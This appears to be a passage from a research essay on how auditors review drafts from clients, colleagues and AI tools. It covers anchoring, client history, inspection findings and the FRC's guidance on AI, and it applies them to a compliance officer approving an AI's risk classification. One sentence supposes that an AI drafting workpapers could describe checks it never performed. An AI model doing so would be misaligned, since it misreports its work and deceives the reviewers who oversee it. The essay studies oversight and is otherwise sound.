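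Henrizi, Himmelsbach and Hunziker (2021), in *Anchoring and adjustment effects on audit judgments*, again found anchoring among 85 auditors in Switzerland. Auditors who knew about such biases were less prone to them. This gives some support to the AI Act's concern with keeping human overseers aware of automation bias, but the support is limited because auditors who have learned about biases may also differ from their colleagues in other ways. Testing whether a warning helps would require giving it to some auditors at random.

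### A reassuring history

A first risk rating can also affect how auditors interpret later evidence. Payne and Ramsay (2005), in *Fraud risk assessments and auditors' professional skepticism*, told some professional auditors that fraud risk had been assessed as low during audit planning, told others it had been assessed as moderate or high, and told a control group nothing about the risk. They then measured skepticism by how truthful the auditors thought the client was.

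Auditors who had received the low assessment were less skeptical than the control group, and those who had received a moderate or high assessment were more skeptical. But senior auditors were no more skeptical after a high assessment than with no assessment, and junior staff were more skeptical than seniors overall. Experience may protect auditors against a manager's attempts to persuade them, as Kaplan and colleagues found, without making them more suspicious in general.

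An auditor can reasonably trust a client more if its risk really is low. That trust becomes a problem when the auditor uses it to dismiss evidence that would have shown the low-risk rating to be wrong.

Sometimes the earlier rating is the audit team's own. *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors’ Risk Assessment Accuracy* reports an experiment with audit staff whose workpapers already contained entries from the previous year. As in earlier research, the prefilled forms made the auditors' risk assessments less accurate. In practice, auditors may miss changes in a client's risks, and a compliance officer who reviews an updated version of last year's product could also miss what has changed.

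The most detailed experiment on how a client's history affects auditors is Bhattacharjee, Moreno and Wright's *The Impact of Prior Estimate Accuracy and Evidence Strength on Auditors’ Scrutiny*. They asked 63 senior auditors, 90% of them from the four largest firms, to assess the value of an investment that had no market price. The value depended on a discount rate, which converts future cash into today's money, so a lower rate makes the investment look more valuable.

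Management wanted a rate of 11% and cited three comparison companies. The company most like the investment used 14.5%, a less similar one used 10.5%, and a poor match used 9%. Some auditors learned that management's past valuations of other investments had been accurate, while the rest learned that they had needed material corrections.

Ten audit partners first judged the case without knowing the client's record. All chose a discount rate of at least 14%, and the average was 14.7%. When they heard about the record, all ten said it would not change their view of the comparison companies, and only one changed the discount rate.

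| Senior auditors' judgments | Accurate history | Inaccurate history |
|---|---|---|
| Scrutiny needed (1–9, where 5 is typical) | 5.33 | 6.57 |
| Reasonableness of the third comparison company (1–7) | 3.45 | 2.30 |
| Discount rate | 12.38% | 14.03% |
| Resulting gain on the investment | $6.7 million | $3.7 million |

The difference in scrutiny is sensible because a client that has often been wrong warrants closer checking. Audit standards also require auditors to look at how earlier estimates turned out. But the client's record doesn't show how closely the third company resembles this investment, and auditors could compare the two directly using the material they had.

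Auditors who heard about an accurate history ended up 63% of the way from the partners' average of 14.7% to management's 11%, while those who heard about an inaccurate history ended up 18% of the way. These figures are a rough measure of management's influence, not a true weight of advice, because the partners were different people with far more experience. The results still suggest that experts can see a client's evidence without moving far towards the client's conclusion.

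Bhattacharjee and colleagues also varied how poor a match the third company was. Auditors who had heard about an accurate history rated the poor match and the very poor match as about equally reasonable, but they did adjust their discount rates for the difference. The very poor match lowered the average gain by about $2.4 million in this group and by about $2.6 million among auditors who had heard about past errors. Hearing about an accurate history seems to have shifted auditors' final judgments in the client's favour without making them ignore the quality of the evidence.

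A second experiment, with a history about obsolete inventory instead of investments, gave consistent results. An AI's good record on earlier products might carry over in the same way. That record could justify a shorter check by the compliance officer, but the officer cannot tell from it whether a match value in this product is a score.

A client can also influence auditors by choosing which true information to show them. *Outside Auditors and the Inside Truth*, published by In Business Phoenix, describes an experiment by Newton and co-authors in which auditors knew the full range of a company's potential payouts in advance. Some then received estimates that supported the company's preferred expense, while others received estimates that better represented the range. Auditors given the one-sided estimates were more than twice as likely to approve management's preference. Newton recommends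 asking for the information management used to develop its estimates.

### How an audit becomes a check of management's arithmetic

Experiments isolate a single influence, but they don't show how auditors normally work. In *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers*, Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015) asked 24 very experienced auditors how they examine complex estimates, such as the value of an asset that nobody trades. Auditors are allowed to build their own estimate, but those interviewed overwhelmingly chose to audit the details of management's.

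Auditors described breaking management's estimate into its elements and verifying them one at a time. The problems they reported are consistent with this method. Auditors failed to notice when an estimate contradicted other company data or conditions outside the company, and they relied too much on specialists to identify and challenge the critical assumptions.

Here is how an estimate could pass every check and still be doubtful. A company expects one of its divisions to produce $10 million in cash next year, with steady growth after that. A simple model values the division at:

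cash next year / (discount rate − growth rate)

Suppose any discount rate from 9% to 11% and any growth rate from 2% to 3% is defensible when valuing a division. Management chooses 9% and 3%, which gives a value of $167 million. The auditor confirms that each rate is within its range and that the arithmetic is correct. But the midpoints of the two ranges give $133 million. If the company's books show the division at $150 million, management's choices avoid the write-down of about $17 million that the midpoints would require. An auditor can check each rate separately without asking why both favour the client.

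Griffith and colleagues attribute auditors' item-by-item checking of estimates to standards and firm policies that emphasise verifying management's model, and to firms dividing the necessary knowledge between auditors and specialists, rather than to laziness. Item-by-item checking is a legitimate way to audit accounts with little uncertainty, such as a list of invoices, but firms extended it to estimates, where it is probably less effective.

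The way regulators inspect audits reinforces the habit, and firms hesitate to change their methods until a clearly better one is available. Auditors who try in good faith to be skeptical work in a system that rewards something other than skepticism. A company could create the same conditions by giving its compliance officer a form with a box for each sentence of the AI's summary.

This seems to conflict with the experiment by Earley and colleagues, in which dividing the judgment into parts made auditors more independent. The results probably differ because the experiment divided the question into likelihood and magnitude, which an auditor would have to consider even if management had never offered a rating. The auditors interviewed by Griffith and colleagues divided management's answer, so anything management had left out was also missing from their list.

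### Too much suspicion

Reviewers can also react too strongly to what they receive. *Client data files and auditor skepticism* reports two experiments with a client's list of unpaid customer invoices. Some versions of the list contained minor errors, such as typing mistakes, blank cells and a total that did not match the balance sheet. Some also contained irrelevant columns, such as customers' phone numbers.

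In one of the experiments, an eye tracker recorded how often 37 auditing students paused on parts of the list. They paused most often when the list had both errors and irrelevant columns, a sign that they found it hard to process. Students who paused more tended to think the account was more likely to be wrong, and students who thought this wanted to test more invoices.

The other experiment tested 97 accounting professionals who averaged nine and a half years in public accounting. Errors in the list made them more suspicious of the account, which is reasonable. Columns irrelevant to whether the account was misstated, such as phone numbers, also led them to choose larger samples, but only when the list contained errors. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a standard test found no significant interaction between the errors and the extra columns, and only a test tailored to the predicted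 pattern supported it.

Auditors have limited time, so effort wasted on an untidy but sound file leaves less for something riskier. The professionals estimated that they already spend 32% of their time cleaning up messy client files.

The result also means that errors seeded to test an approval gate should not look untidy, or the test will measure how well reviewers notice untidiness.

### Outside the laboratory

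Most of these experiments used fewer than 100 auditors. A study with about 30 people in each of two groups can easily miss effects smaller than roughly 0.7 standard deviations, and a striking result may exaggerate the true effect. Sample size is less of a worry for the difference in discount rates that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found, which works out at about 1.3 standard deviations.

The cases were also hypothetical and short. Henrizi and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks were simpler than those practising auditors face. In the invoice experiment, the professionals looked at the client's list for an average of one minute. An auditor on a real engagement could call the client, request the contracts or return to the file the next day.

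*Archival Evidence on Bias in Auditors’ Assessment of Client Risk* reports that in real audits, auditors acted more conservatively when clients appeared riskier, even after controlling for the clients' actual risk. Archival records avoid the artificial setting of an experiment, but the researcher has to estimate the actual risk, and an auditor may have known something the estimate left out.

The participants in these experiments generally worked alone, whereas a real audit team has managers and partners who might correct a junior colleague. In the valuation experiment, only four of the 63 seniors were ready to reach a final conclusion. But the client's history affected whether they would seek help. About three quarters of those who had heard about past errors chose a response that showed greater concern, nearly always calling the manager immediately, compared with about half of those who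 had heard that the client's history was accurate. A manager is less likely to correct a problem that the senior auditor has not raised.

The participants in these experiments also did not risk a lawsuit. Joyce and Biddle noted that, in practice, auditors may be liable if financial statements are unrepresentative. Liability might well make them work harder, though higher stakes did not weaken anchoring among the students in Nairobi.

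In real audits, auditors also face pressure to agree with the client. Most US public companies announce their annual earnings before the auditors have finished. *An Investigation of Auditors' Judgments When Companies Release Earnings Before Audit Completion* (2019) reports an experiment in which audit partners and senior managers became less likely to recommend corrections once the client had announced its earnings. A compliance officer would face similar pressure if the AI had drafted "not high-risk" and the sales team had already announced the launch date.

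## What do audit files and inspections show about sign-off in practice?

Audit firms' files show how auditors behave with real clients and deadlines. Bedard and Graham (2011), the study that recorded management's lenient ratings of control flaws, used files from 2004 and 2005. Those were the first two years in which large US companies and their auditors both had to report on financial controls. Bentley University's *Why We Need Independent Auditors* reports that the study also found that auditors, rather than management, had detected 72% of the deficiencies.

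*Complying with Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404* (2010), a guide for companies, describes what appear to be the same records. They cover 44 audit engagements and about 4,000 deficiencies. Tests of controls uncovered more than 80% of the deficiencies. To test a control over payments, for example, an auditor might pick 40 payments and look for evidence that the right person approved each one.

These figures support testing the controls directly instead of relying on the client's list of problems. If auditors found 72% of 4,000 deficiencies, they found 2,880, and an auditor who read only management's list would have seen at most the other 1,120. Even after correcting every lenient grade on that list, the auditor would have missed most of the deficiencies. A compliance officer who reads only the AI's summary would likewise miss any problem the summary leaves out.

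Nobody recorded the flaws that both sides missed, so the 72% is not a catch rate. Managers may have fixed some problems before anyone recorded them, which would understate their share. Both sides were new to the task, and management may have improved since. The records came from audit firms, which earn fees for this kind of testing. Still, these biases would have to be very large for management's list to be close to complete.

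Bedard and Graham also found many control flaws at companies whose auditors gave a clean opinion on the controls. Part of the reason is that the opinion describes the controls at year-end, and companies had fixed some material weaknesses by then. Counting only adverse opinions would therefore understate what the testing achieved.

### The office's other clients

Auditors' judgments in real audits may also depend on who else they audit. *Archival Evidence on Bias in Auditors’ Assessment of Client Risk* compares each client with the other clients of the same audit office. Suppose two manufacturers are equally risky, but one is audited by an office with mostly stable utilities as clients and the other by an office with mostly biotech start-ups. The results suggest that auditors are more conservative with the manufacturer audited alongside utilities, which looks risky beside them, even though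 the evidence alone would justify treating both manufacturers alike. Clients that look risky in this way also pay higher fees and are more likely to change auditors the following year.

Anchoring is one explanation, but an office with few experienced auditors may sensibly assign them to its riskiest clients, which could produce a similar pattern without any bias.

The anchor in this study is a group of other companies, so the result doesn't show whether auditors defer to the client's own answer, though it suggests that reviewers' standards can shift with the cases they have been reviewing. A compliance officer may find a recruitment tool more alarming after a month of reviewing spam filters than after a month of reviewing facial recognition.

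### How inspectors choose and grade files

In the United States, the PCAOB inspects audit firms every year if they audit more than 100 public companies, and once every three years otherwise. Inspectors pick some finished audits and examine parts of each file. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) covers 64 audits. Inspectors chose 48 mainly because of risk and 12 at random, and a team that studies particular topics chose the other four. Within each file, they concentrated on complex areas and on those where auditors often make mistakes.

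A "Part I.A deficiency", the most serious category of finding that the PCAOB routinely publishes, means that the audit firm issued its opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it.

The UK regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), inspects audits at the 12 largest firms annually and at smaller ones at least every three or six years, depending on their clients. It grades each audit from "good" to "significant improvements required". The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) covers inspections of 116 audits, 103 of them by the six largest firms. Inspectors judged that 79% needed no more than limited improvements, the same share as a year earlier, and that three needed significant improvements, down from ten.

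| Inspection year (UK cycle) | US: Big Four audits with too little evidence | UK: six largest firms' audits needing more than limited improvements |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 (2022/23) | 26% | 24% |
| 2023 (2023/24) | 26% | 26% |
| 2024 (2024/25) | 20% | 14% |
| 2025 (2025/26) | 8% | 17% |

The two regulators apply different tests, so the columns show each country's trend but can't be used to compare audit quality between countries. The US figures up to 2024 come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025), which also gives 12% for 2020 and 16% for 2021. The 2025 figure comes from Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026).

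Results outside the largest firms are much worse. Flook reports that the US firms BDO and Grant Thornton had deficiency rates of 34% and 33% in 2025. Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 46% of audits in 2023 and 39% in 2024. In the UK, 54% of audits by firms outside the largest six needed more than limited improvements, though this figure is based on only 13 audits.

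The fall in the American rate from 20% to 8% in one year has attracted suspicion. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that the trend since 2022 would have lowered the rate only to 17%. Even another six-point fall, like the previous year's, would have left it at 14%. The PCAOB published a staff study to explain the earlier improvement but none for this larger one.

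The fall in the deficiency rate is weak evidence that Big Four auditors now challenge their clients more, because the rate also depends on the inspectors' standards, and the regulator was changing during 2025. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the regulator's chair lost her post in July and that it brought 37 disciplinary cases that year, down from 51 in 2024. These changes don't show that inspectors became more lenient, and they still faulted a third of the audits at BDO and Grant Thornton.

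### What a deficiency means

When inspectors find a deficiency in an audit, they often can't tell whether the company's accounts were wrong, because they have the auditor's file and the company's public disclosures but no direct access to its managers or books. Over three years they found deficiencies in 36 KPMG audits, and in two of these cases the company later corrected a misstatement in its accounts. Others may have had errors that nobody has found.

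Sometimes the missing work does hide an error. In one audit by BDO's UK firm, the team did too little to check the value of a parent company's investments and overlooked a material misstatement.

The regulators' test has an advantage over an approval rate for judging reviewers. If the compliance officer approves a correct classification without opening the file, an inspector would still fault the decision because the officer had no evidence for it.

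A clean inspection is less informative. An auditor can collect plenty of evidence and still interpret it in the client's favour. The inspector might not notice, because the file can't show what the auditor would have concluded from different evidence. The file may also understate an auditor's work, since an auditor who questioned management hard but wrote nothing down can look the same as one who asked nothing.

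The rates do not describe audits in general either. Of the KPMG audits that inspectors chose for their risk between 2023 and 2025, 22% were deficient, compared with 11% of the others. The 2025 rate of 13% may therefore be too high for KPMG's audits as a whole. But inspectors read only parts of each file and may miss deficiencies elsewhere. All eight deficient audits in 2025 were chosen for risk. None of the 12 chosen at random was deficient, but a sample that small is compatible with a true deficiency rate as high as about 22%.

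The FRC tested its selection method this year by adding lower-risk audits from the six largest firms. It found no significant difference in quality between the high-risk and lower-risk groups. This is a reason for caution if an organisation plans to check only the AI drafts it considers risky.

The PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to use each audit firm's internal assessments to identify risky clients, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). He said this could allow more inspections. Inspectors would then start from a risk rating prepared by the firm they are inspecting, much as auditors start from management's. Random selections would matter more, because they can reveal problems that the firm has not noticed or has rated too leniently.

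### Accepting the client's assumptions

One of the deficient KPMG audits closely resembles the approval of an AI's summary. A financial company had hired a specialist to help value some of its assets, and KPMG had identified the valuation as a significant risk. The auditors chose to test the company's valuation process. According to the PCAOB, they evaluated whether the significant assumptions were reasonable only by reading the specialist's memorandum and comparing certain assumptions with the company's own valuation policy.

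The comparison could have shown that the company broke its policy, but not that the policy was too generous. An officer would make the same mistake by checking the AI's summary against the sales brochure, when both describe the recruitment tool as a simple format converter and both could be wrong. The auditors had also assessed the specialist's knowledge and skill, but a competent specialist can still produce a poor valuation from management's assumptions.

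Inspectors at Britain's Financial Reporting Council find similar problems in audits of impairment, the loss a company must record when an asset is worth less than the value on the company's books. To decide whether there is a loss, management forecasts the cash the asset will produce and chooses a discount rate. The inspectors had findings in 49% of the inspections that covered impairment, most commonly about how auditors evaluated and challenged key assumptions and judgments.

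That figure was 47% a year earlier, so there is no sign of improvement. By contrast, findings on provisions for future losses, which also depend on estimates, fell from 50% of inspections to 30%. Auditors can evidently get better at examining some estimates without getting better at others.

The FRC inspected 14 audits by BDO's UK firm, and half needed more than limited improvements. In six of the 14, there was too little evidence that the team had challenged key assumptions behind the value of assets and liabilities. In five of those six, there was also too little evidence to support how the team had used its own expert. Using an expert helps little if the auditor doesn't challenge the expert's conclusions either.

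Audit firms commonly attribute such findings to reliance on assumed knowledge and on the previous year's work, confirmation bias, and familiarity with the client. These are the firms' own explanations, and familiarity can't account for every case, because three of KPMG's eight deficient audits, including the one with the specialist's memorandum, were the firm's first audit of that company.

The FRC singled out a better approach in another BDO audit, where the team worked out its own expected range for a key assumption. This gave the team a strong basis for challenging management's figure. If management uses a growth rate of 4%, an auditor who asks only whether that is reasonable can usually find some support for it, but one who has already derived a range of 1% to 3% from market data has a specific disagreement to resolve.

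### Did the manager really review it?

Auditors also have to judge approval gates inside the companies they audit. In many controls, which accountants call management review controls, a manager looks over an estimate or report and approves it. Fogarty, Beasley and Prawitt (2020), in *Perspectives on Management Review Controls*, define them as reviews in which knowledgeable people examine aggregated financial information or estimates precisely enough to detect misstatements. Examples include comparing actual spending with the budget and judging whether an asset's estimated value is reasonable.

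Whether such a control works depends on the manager's judgment, which a signature doesn't reveal. Fogarty and colleagues point out that a manager under pressure to meet an earnings target may discount bad news or fail to look for it.

In three of KPMG's eight deficient audits, the PCAOB criticised the firm because it "did not evaluate the specific review procedures" that managers had performed:

- At a health-care company, managers reviewed actual production costs and their differences from standard costs. KPMG did not evaluate how they made sure that their information was accurate and complete, or that the costs belonged in the value of the inventory.
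- At an industrial company, someone had to approve changes to a computer system before they went live. KPMG did not evaluate how that person checked that the changes had gone through proper testing and approval. Because of this gap, the firm's test of an automated purchasing control that relied on the same system was also insufficient.
- At a financial company, managers reviewed who had access to information for recovering customers' assets. KPMG did not evaluate how they judged whether that access was reasonable, including how long it lasted.

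The PCAOB's criticisms imply that an auditor should find out what the manager looked at in such a review, what would have prompted a question, and what happened to the questions that arose.

Suppose a finance manager compares each line of a monthly cost report with the budget and signs the report. The auditor first has to establish that the report is complete. If it leaves out a warehouse, the manager can check every line and still miss the warehouse's costs.

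The threshold that triggers a manager's questions can also be too high. If the manager questions only differences above 10%, an error of up to $6 million can pass without a question on a line budgeted at $60 million. If the auditor treats errors above $5 million as material, this review can miss a material error even when the manager performs it perfectly before signing.

A written trigger also lets the auditor check whether the reviews took place. If costs differed from the budget by more than 10% nine times during the year, the auditor should find nine questions from the manager. If there are only two, the manager probably skipped some reviews or did them carelessly. If there are nine but each ends with "discussed, no issue", the auditor still has to find out what explained the differences. This check is more informative than an approval rate because the auditor can use the cost report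 to count how many questions the manager should have asked.

In a fourth KPMG case, a bank assigned a risk rating to each commercial loan and used the ratings to estimate its credit losses. An internal team independently reviewed a sample of the ratings each year. KPMG tested this control but did not evaluate the team's not having finished its review for all the lending units in the year's plan. A company that has a second officer reclassify a sample of AI-assessed products could make the same mistake if it assumes that an approved review plan was carried out in full.

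Managers complain that the demand for evidence has gone too far. Fogarty and colleagues held 24 interviews with accounting staff at eight public companies and eight interviews with the companies' auditors. The staff thought auditors wanted a record of every detail, including the data, discussions and reasoning. Because the judgments were subjective, each record led to more questions and then more records. Many blamed the PCAOB's inspections.

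They have an obvious interest in less paperwork, and the auditing and finance professions funded the research. But their complaint has some merit. A manager who spends an hour describing a review has an hour less for reviewing, and a long description doesn't prove that the manager thought carefully. Records of the questions raised and how they were resolved are probably more useful than a narrative, because someone can check them against the underlying figures.

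Written descriptions can also be false. In one of 58 KPMG audits, the published audit report described procedures that the firm had not performed. An AI that drafts workpapers could easily add similar descriptions, since describing a check is much quicker than doing it.

### What regulators say about AI drafts

Inspections have so far revealed little about how auditors review AI drafts. The FRC saw only limited use of generative AI in the audits it inspected in 2025/26, nearly all of which covered financial years ending between June 2024 and May 2025. It reports that some firms now use these tools to perform audit procedures and generate documentation.

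American staff guidance is older and less detailed. In July 2024, the PCAOB published its *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (2024) after asking audit firms and companies how they used generative AI. The update gives the staff's views and sets no rules. Some firms let employees use AI for first drafts of audit memos, according to Going Concern's *The PCAOB Asked Big Firms How They’re Using Generative AI*. WICPA's *PCAOB releases report on auditors and generative AI* (2024) reports that the PCAOB staff stressed human involvement and expected AI to augment people, not replace them.

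In November 2025, PCAOB board member Christina Ho said the regulator had fallen behind and called for clear principles on how firms should validate AI models, document their use and control quality, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). In 2026, existing standards still largely cover AI tools in audits, according to CalCPA's *AI Standard Setting Regulation in Audit Part 1*.

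The FRC went further on 30 March 2026, when it published its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance*. The regulator describes it as the first guidance from any audit regulator on using generative and agentic AI in audits. Hinks (2026) reports in *Auditors warned they remain accountable despite use of AI* that people remain accountable for audit quality. The guidance also explains what a reviewer might do to earn that responsibility.

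According to the FRC, review may involve forming an independent view and comparing the AI's output with it. For example, the auditor could read the source of an AI summary, or identify possible risks without relying on the AI's list. The FRC leaves the extent of the review to professional judgment and accepts a lighter review if the tool has performed well in tests and staff know how to use it.

An accurate output can still mislead a reviewer. The FRC gives the example of an AI that searches contracts for leases and summarises the relevant sections. An auditor might mistake the output for a summary of the entire contracts and not look for other obligations that belong in the accounts. A more accurate AI would not prevent this, because the auditor would still need to know what the AI was asked to summarise.

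The FRC describes two cases at a hypothetical firm. In one, an AI summarises a client's board minutes, with a citation for each point. The auditor must still read the minutes and confirm that the summary is complete and accurate. The firm considered whether a more sophisticated tool might make this unnecessary, but doubted that current models would be consistently good enough.

This protects against omissions much better than looking up the citations would. But it gives up much of the time a summary could save, although the auditor can concentrate on the most important passages. The example doesn't require auditors to form a view before they see the summary, so the AI may still influence what they notice in the minutes.

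In the other case, which involves risk classification, an AI searches the client's sales contracts for signs, such as refund terms or contingent payments, that the company may have recorded revenue wrongly. It helps produce a risk score for each contract, and auditors examine the contracts that score above a threshold. The auditor checks whether the overall result fits what the team knows about the client, but nobody reviews the classifications one by one. The AI refers uncertain cases to the auditor.

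The firm gets its confidence mainly from testing the tool before use. The FRC reasons that when no human checks each contract, the tool's performance in tests is a good guide to its performance on real audits. Relying on tests is more candid than adding an approval button and assuming someone will catch the errors, but it depends on the test contracts resembling the client's.

The greatest danger is that the tool gives a risky contract a low score, because the auditors may then never open it. The firm tells them to watch for signs that the tool has misjudged contracts, but they will mostly see the ones it has flagged. They could learn more by also examining a random sample of low-scoring contracts, as the FRC did with lower-risk audits.

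The FRC expects the file to show how the AI affected the audit. In the board-minutes case, the auditor records that they used the tool, how its output informed any further work, and what they concluded about the minutes. An inspector could see from this record whether the auditor followed up on the summary.

The FRC also plans to review how the largest firms govern, control and monitor generative AI in their audits, and to publish what it observes. Whether the review shows how well auditors check AI drafts will depend on what the FRC examines. A firm can have a sound policy on human review and train everyone in it without knowing how many errors planted in a draft its auditors would find.

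## Do reviewers treat an AI's draft differently from a person's?

Most research on auditors concerns drafts by a client or a colleague. Researchers have found that reviewers sometimes read an AI's draft with more suspicion than a person's and sometimes with less.

Algorithm aversion means giving a computer's advice less weight than the same advice from a person. *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) describes several examples. In one experiment, the same stock forecast changed people's own predictions more when they believed it came from a person. In another, people predicting students' performance preferred human predictions to an algorithm's, even after feedback showed that the algorithm was more accurate. The opposite tendency, giving a computer's advice more weight, is called automation bias.

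The experiment by Commerford and colleagues suggests that distrust of an AI can make a reviewer less critical of someone else. So even if algorithm aversion were the stronger tendency and reviewers were slower to accept AI drafts than a colleague's, the AI drafts would not necessarily be safer to put through an approval gate.

### Distrusting the AI and believing the client

Commerford and colleagues asked 170 senior auditors from the four largest firms to audit a fictional bank. The bank's estimate of its losses on unpaid loans depended on the value of the property securing them. Many appraisals were out of date, so both the bank and the audit firm had adjusted them upwards for rising prices. The audit firm used three price indices, but the bank used only the two that gave the highest property values, which made its loans look safer and its earnings $28 million higher.

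All the auditors saw the same contrary evidence from their own firm. Some were told that it came from the firm's human specialists, and others that it came from its AI system. The researchers also varied whether the bank had updated its property values by applying market data uniformly to all loans or by having its loan officers and credit analysts use their own judgment and a variety of methods. The auditors then proposed a correction to the bank's figure.

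| Source of the contrary evidence | Average correction when the bank relied on staff judgment | Average correction when the bank used a uniform method |
|---|---|---|
| Human specialists | $22.1 million | $19.8 million |
| AI system | $19.9 million | $11.2 million |

An auditor who fully accepted the firm's evidence would have proposed $28 million. When the bank's method was uniform, auditors moved 71% of the way to that figure if the evidence came from human specialists and 40% if it came from the AI. When the bank relied on staff judgment, the difference between the AI and the specialists was small enough to be due to chance.

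The auditors had two estimates, so giving less weight to the AI's meant giving more to the bank's. Their distrust of the AI therefore helped the bank, which had a reason to overstate its earnings. The bank's uniform method did not justify the extra trust, because management had chosen the indices, and replacing a single one would have changed the estimated property value for every loan.

Auditors rated the bank's evidence more highly when its method was uniform, whether the contrary evidence came from the AI or from specialists. But the higher rating led to smaller corrections only when the contrary evidence came from the AI. The auditors also agreed about equally strongly that their firm considered the AI and the specialists credible. So a company that approves an AI tool can't assume its staff will give the tool's output the same weight as an expert's.

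The evidence that the bank's method changed how auditors treated the AI is weaker than it appears in the table. Commerford and colleagues excluded 29 auditors who gave wrong answers about who had supplied the evidence or how the bank had made its estimate. When they are included, the effect is no longer clear (p = 0.16 in a one-sided test). Only 4% of the participants had worked with AI on an audit, and daily users might react differently.

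In this experiment the AI gave a second opinion on the bank's estimate, whereas the compliance officer reviews the AI's own draft. The officer could still have to choose between the AI's answer and the product team's. Suppose the AI drafts "high-risk" for the recruitment tool, and the product team responds with a neat checklist that points to "not high-risk". An officer who distrusts AI will tend to side with the product team, so algorithm aversion would weaken the check. If the AI drafts "not high-risk", the same distrust may improve the check by sending the officer to the technical documentation, which describes the scoring feature.

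The definition of independent judgment suggests another test, in which the file and draft stay the same and only the drafter's name changes. A reviewer may reasonably check an unreliable drafter's work more closely, but once they have read the evidence, the name should not affect the verdict.

### What reduces the distrust

Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, tested this with 98 audit managers. In their scenario, a client had set aside money for insurance claims, and the audit firm's evidence suggested the amount was $28 million too low. The evidence came from either a human specialist or an AI, with either a brief outline of the method and assumptions or a fuller, more precise account.

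With the brief outline, managers proposed smaller corrections when the evidence came from the AI than when it came from the human specialist. With the fuller account, they relied more on the AI and less on the specialist, so the two had about the same influence. Commerford and Holman attribute this to managers judging the evidence by its source when they had little to examine and by its content when they had more.

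The lower reliance on the human specialist supports this explanation. If managers had been impressed by a longer memo, they should have trusted both sources more. But the underlying evidence was the same throughout, so the experiment can't show whether they would have noticed a detailed explanation that was wrong, which an AI can write as quickly as a correct one.

Some experienced auditors may discount AI for reasons that have little to do with its explanations. In *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?*, Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026) asked highly experienced auditors to rank their professional skills. Most ranked analytical thinking and problem solving among their strongest, and advanced data analytics and IT among their weakest. Some then wrote about their strongest skills and others about their weakest.

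Next, the auditors assessed a discount rate that management had set aggressively. In every version of the case, a valuation specialist told them so, but the versions differed in how heavily the specialist had relied on AI. When the specialist had relied heavily on AI, auditors who had written about their weakest skills gave the advice less weight and thought the specialist less competent, while auditors who had written about their strengths did neither.

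Moone (2026), in *Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice*, describes experiments with participants recruited through several large audit firms in the Netherlands. In a second experiment, auditors who had written about their strengths gave AI-reliant advice more weight than a neutral group who had written about what they saw on their way to work.

Peecher and colleagues think the auditors were protecting themselves. If a firm keeps praising digital skills that an experienced auditor lacks, AI-based advice can make the auditor feel that their expertise is becoming obsolete. As with the bank, the client benefited, because auditors who discounted the specialist's advice were more willing to accept management's rate.

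The specialist gave sound advice in every version, so relying on it more was always an improvement. Auditors who feel secure might also accept bad AI-supported advice more readily, but testing that would require a version in which the specialist was wrong. A person delivered the advice each time, so the result may reflect how auditors see colleagues who use AI more than how they would treat a draft that comes straight from a machine.

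Other professionals show no general distrust of AI. Estep, Griffith and MacKenzie gave 115 financial executives a case that included an auditor's estimate of a patent's value, according to Wisconsin School of Business' *Are Financial Managers Ready to Act on AI Audit Data?* (2026). They varied whether the estimate came from a person or an AI system, and whether the executive's company used people or AI for its financial reporting.

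Executives whose company used only people found the AI's estimate almost as reasonable as a person's. Those whose company used AI found it far more reasonable than a person's. They also accepted values nearly 20% closer to the auditor's recommendation when it came from AI, a difference of $1,045,391 on this one patent.

The result suggests that people find an AI's answer more acceptable when their organisation treats AI as a normal way to do the work. It doesn't show that years of working with AI make people trust it, because the companies were part of the fictional case. The software company could come to treat AI as normal soon after the AI starts to draft every classification.

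### Deferring to the machine

Peters (2022), in *Auditor Automation Usage and Professional Skepticism*, found that auditors were less skeptical of work by automated tools than of the same work by a member of the audit team, which is the opposite of algorithm aversion. An exercise that put auditors in a mindset to argue against things reduced the difference. Similarly, auditors in Brown's experiment became stricter after arguing against proposals in a planning meeting.

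Some of this deference may arise because the reviewer didn't write the draft, which is also true when a colleague wrote it. Li, Gold and colleagues studied auditors who used a data test that pointed to possible fraud. Of those who had developed the test, 54% concluded that more work was needed and took the matter to their supervisor or the client's management, compared with 26% of those who had inherited it, according to AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*. The abstract, which NC State published, suggests that auditors feel less ownership of a test that someone else built.

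Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes an experiment in which auditors' conclusions depended on how sophisticated they believed a data tool to be. The effect disappeared when a supervisor expressed concern that auditors had not been sensitive enough to signs of a misstatement.

Auditors may have shown aversion in the bank experiment and deference in Peters's experiment because they leaned towards the conclusion that caused them less trouble. In the bank experiment, accepting the AI's evidence meant confronting the client about $28 million. Accepting an automated tool's work, as in Peters's experiment, usually leaves an auditor with less to do. *Mitigating the Influence of Motivated Reasoning on Auditor Judgment* (Zhou, 2018) describes a bias that could produce this pattern, in which auditors favour conclusions that suit their incentives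 over those that the evidence best supports.

Neither experiment tested this explanation. If it is right, reviewers will tend to distrust an AI's draft when it creates work and trust it when it saves work. A draft that clears a product for launch would then get a lenient review, even from an officer who claims not to trust AI.

### After the AI has done the work

An AI might also affect how well people judge work it had no part in. Holmstrom and Peters plan to test this in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, a registered study for which they set out their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have published results.

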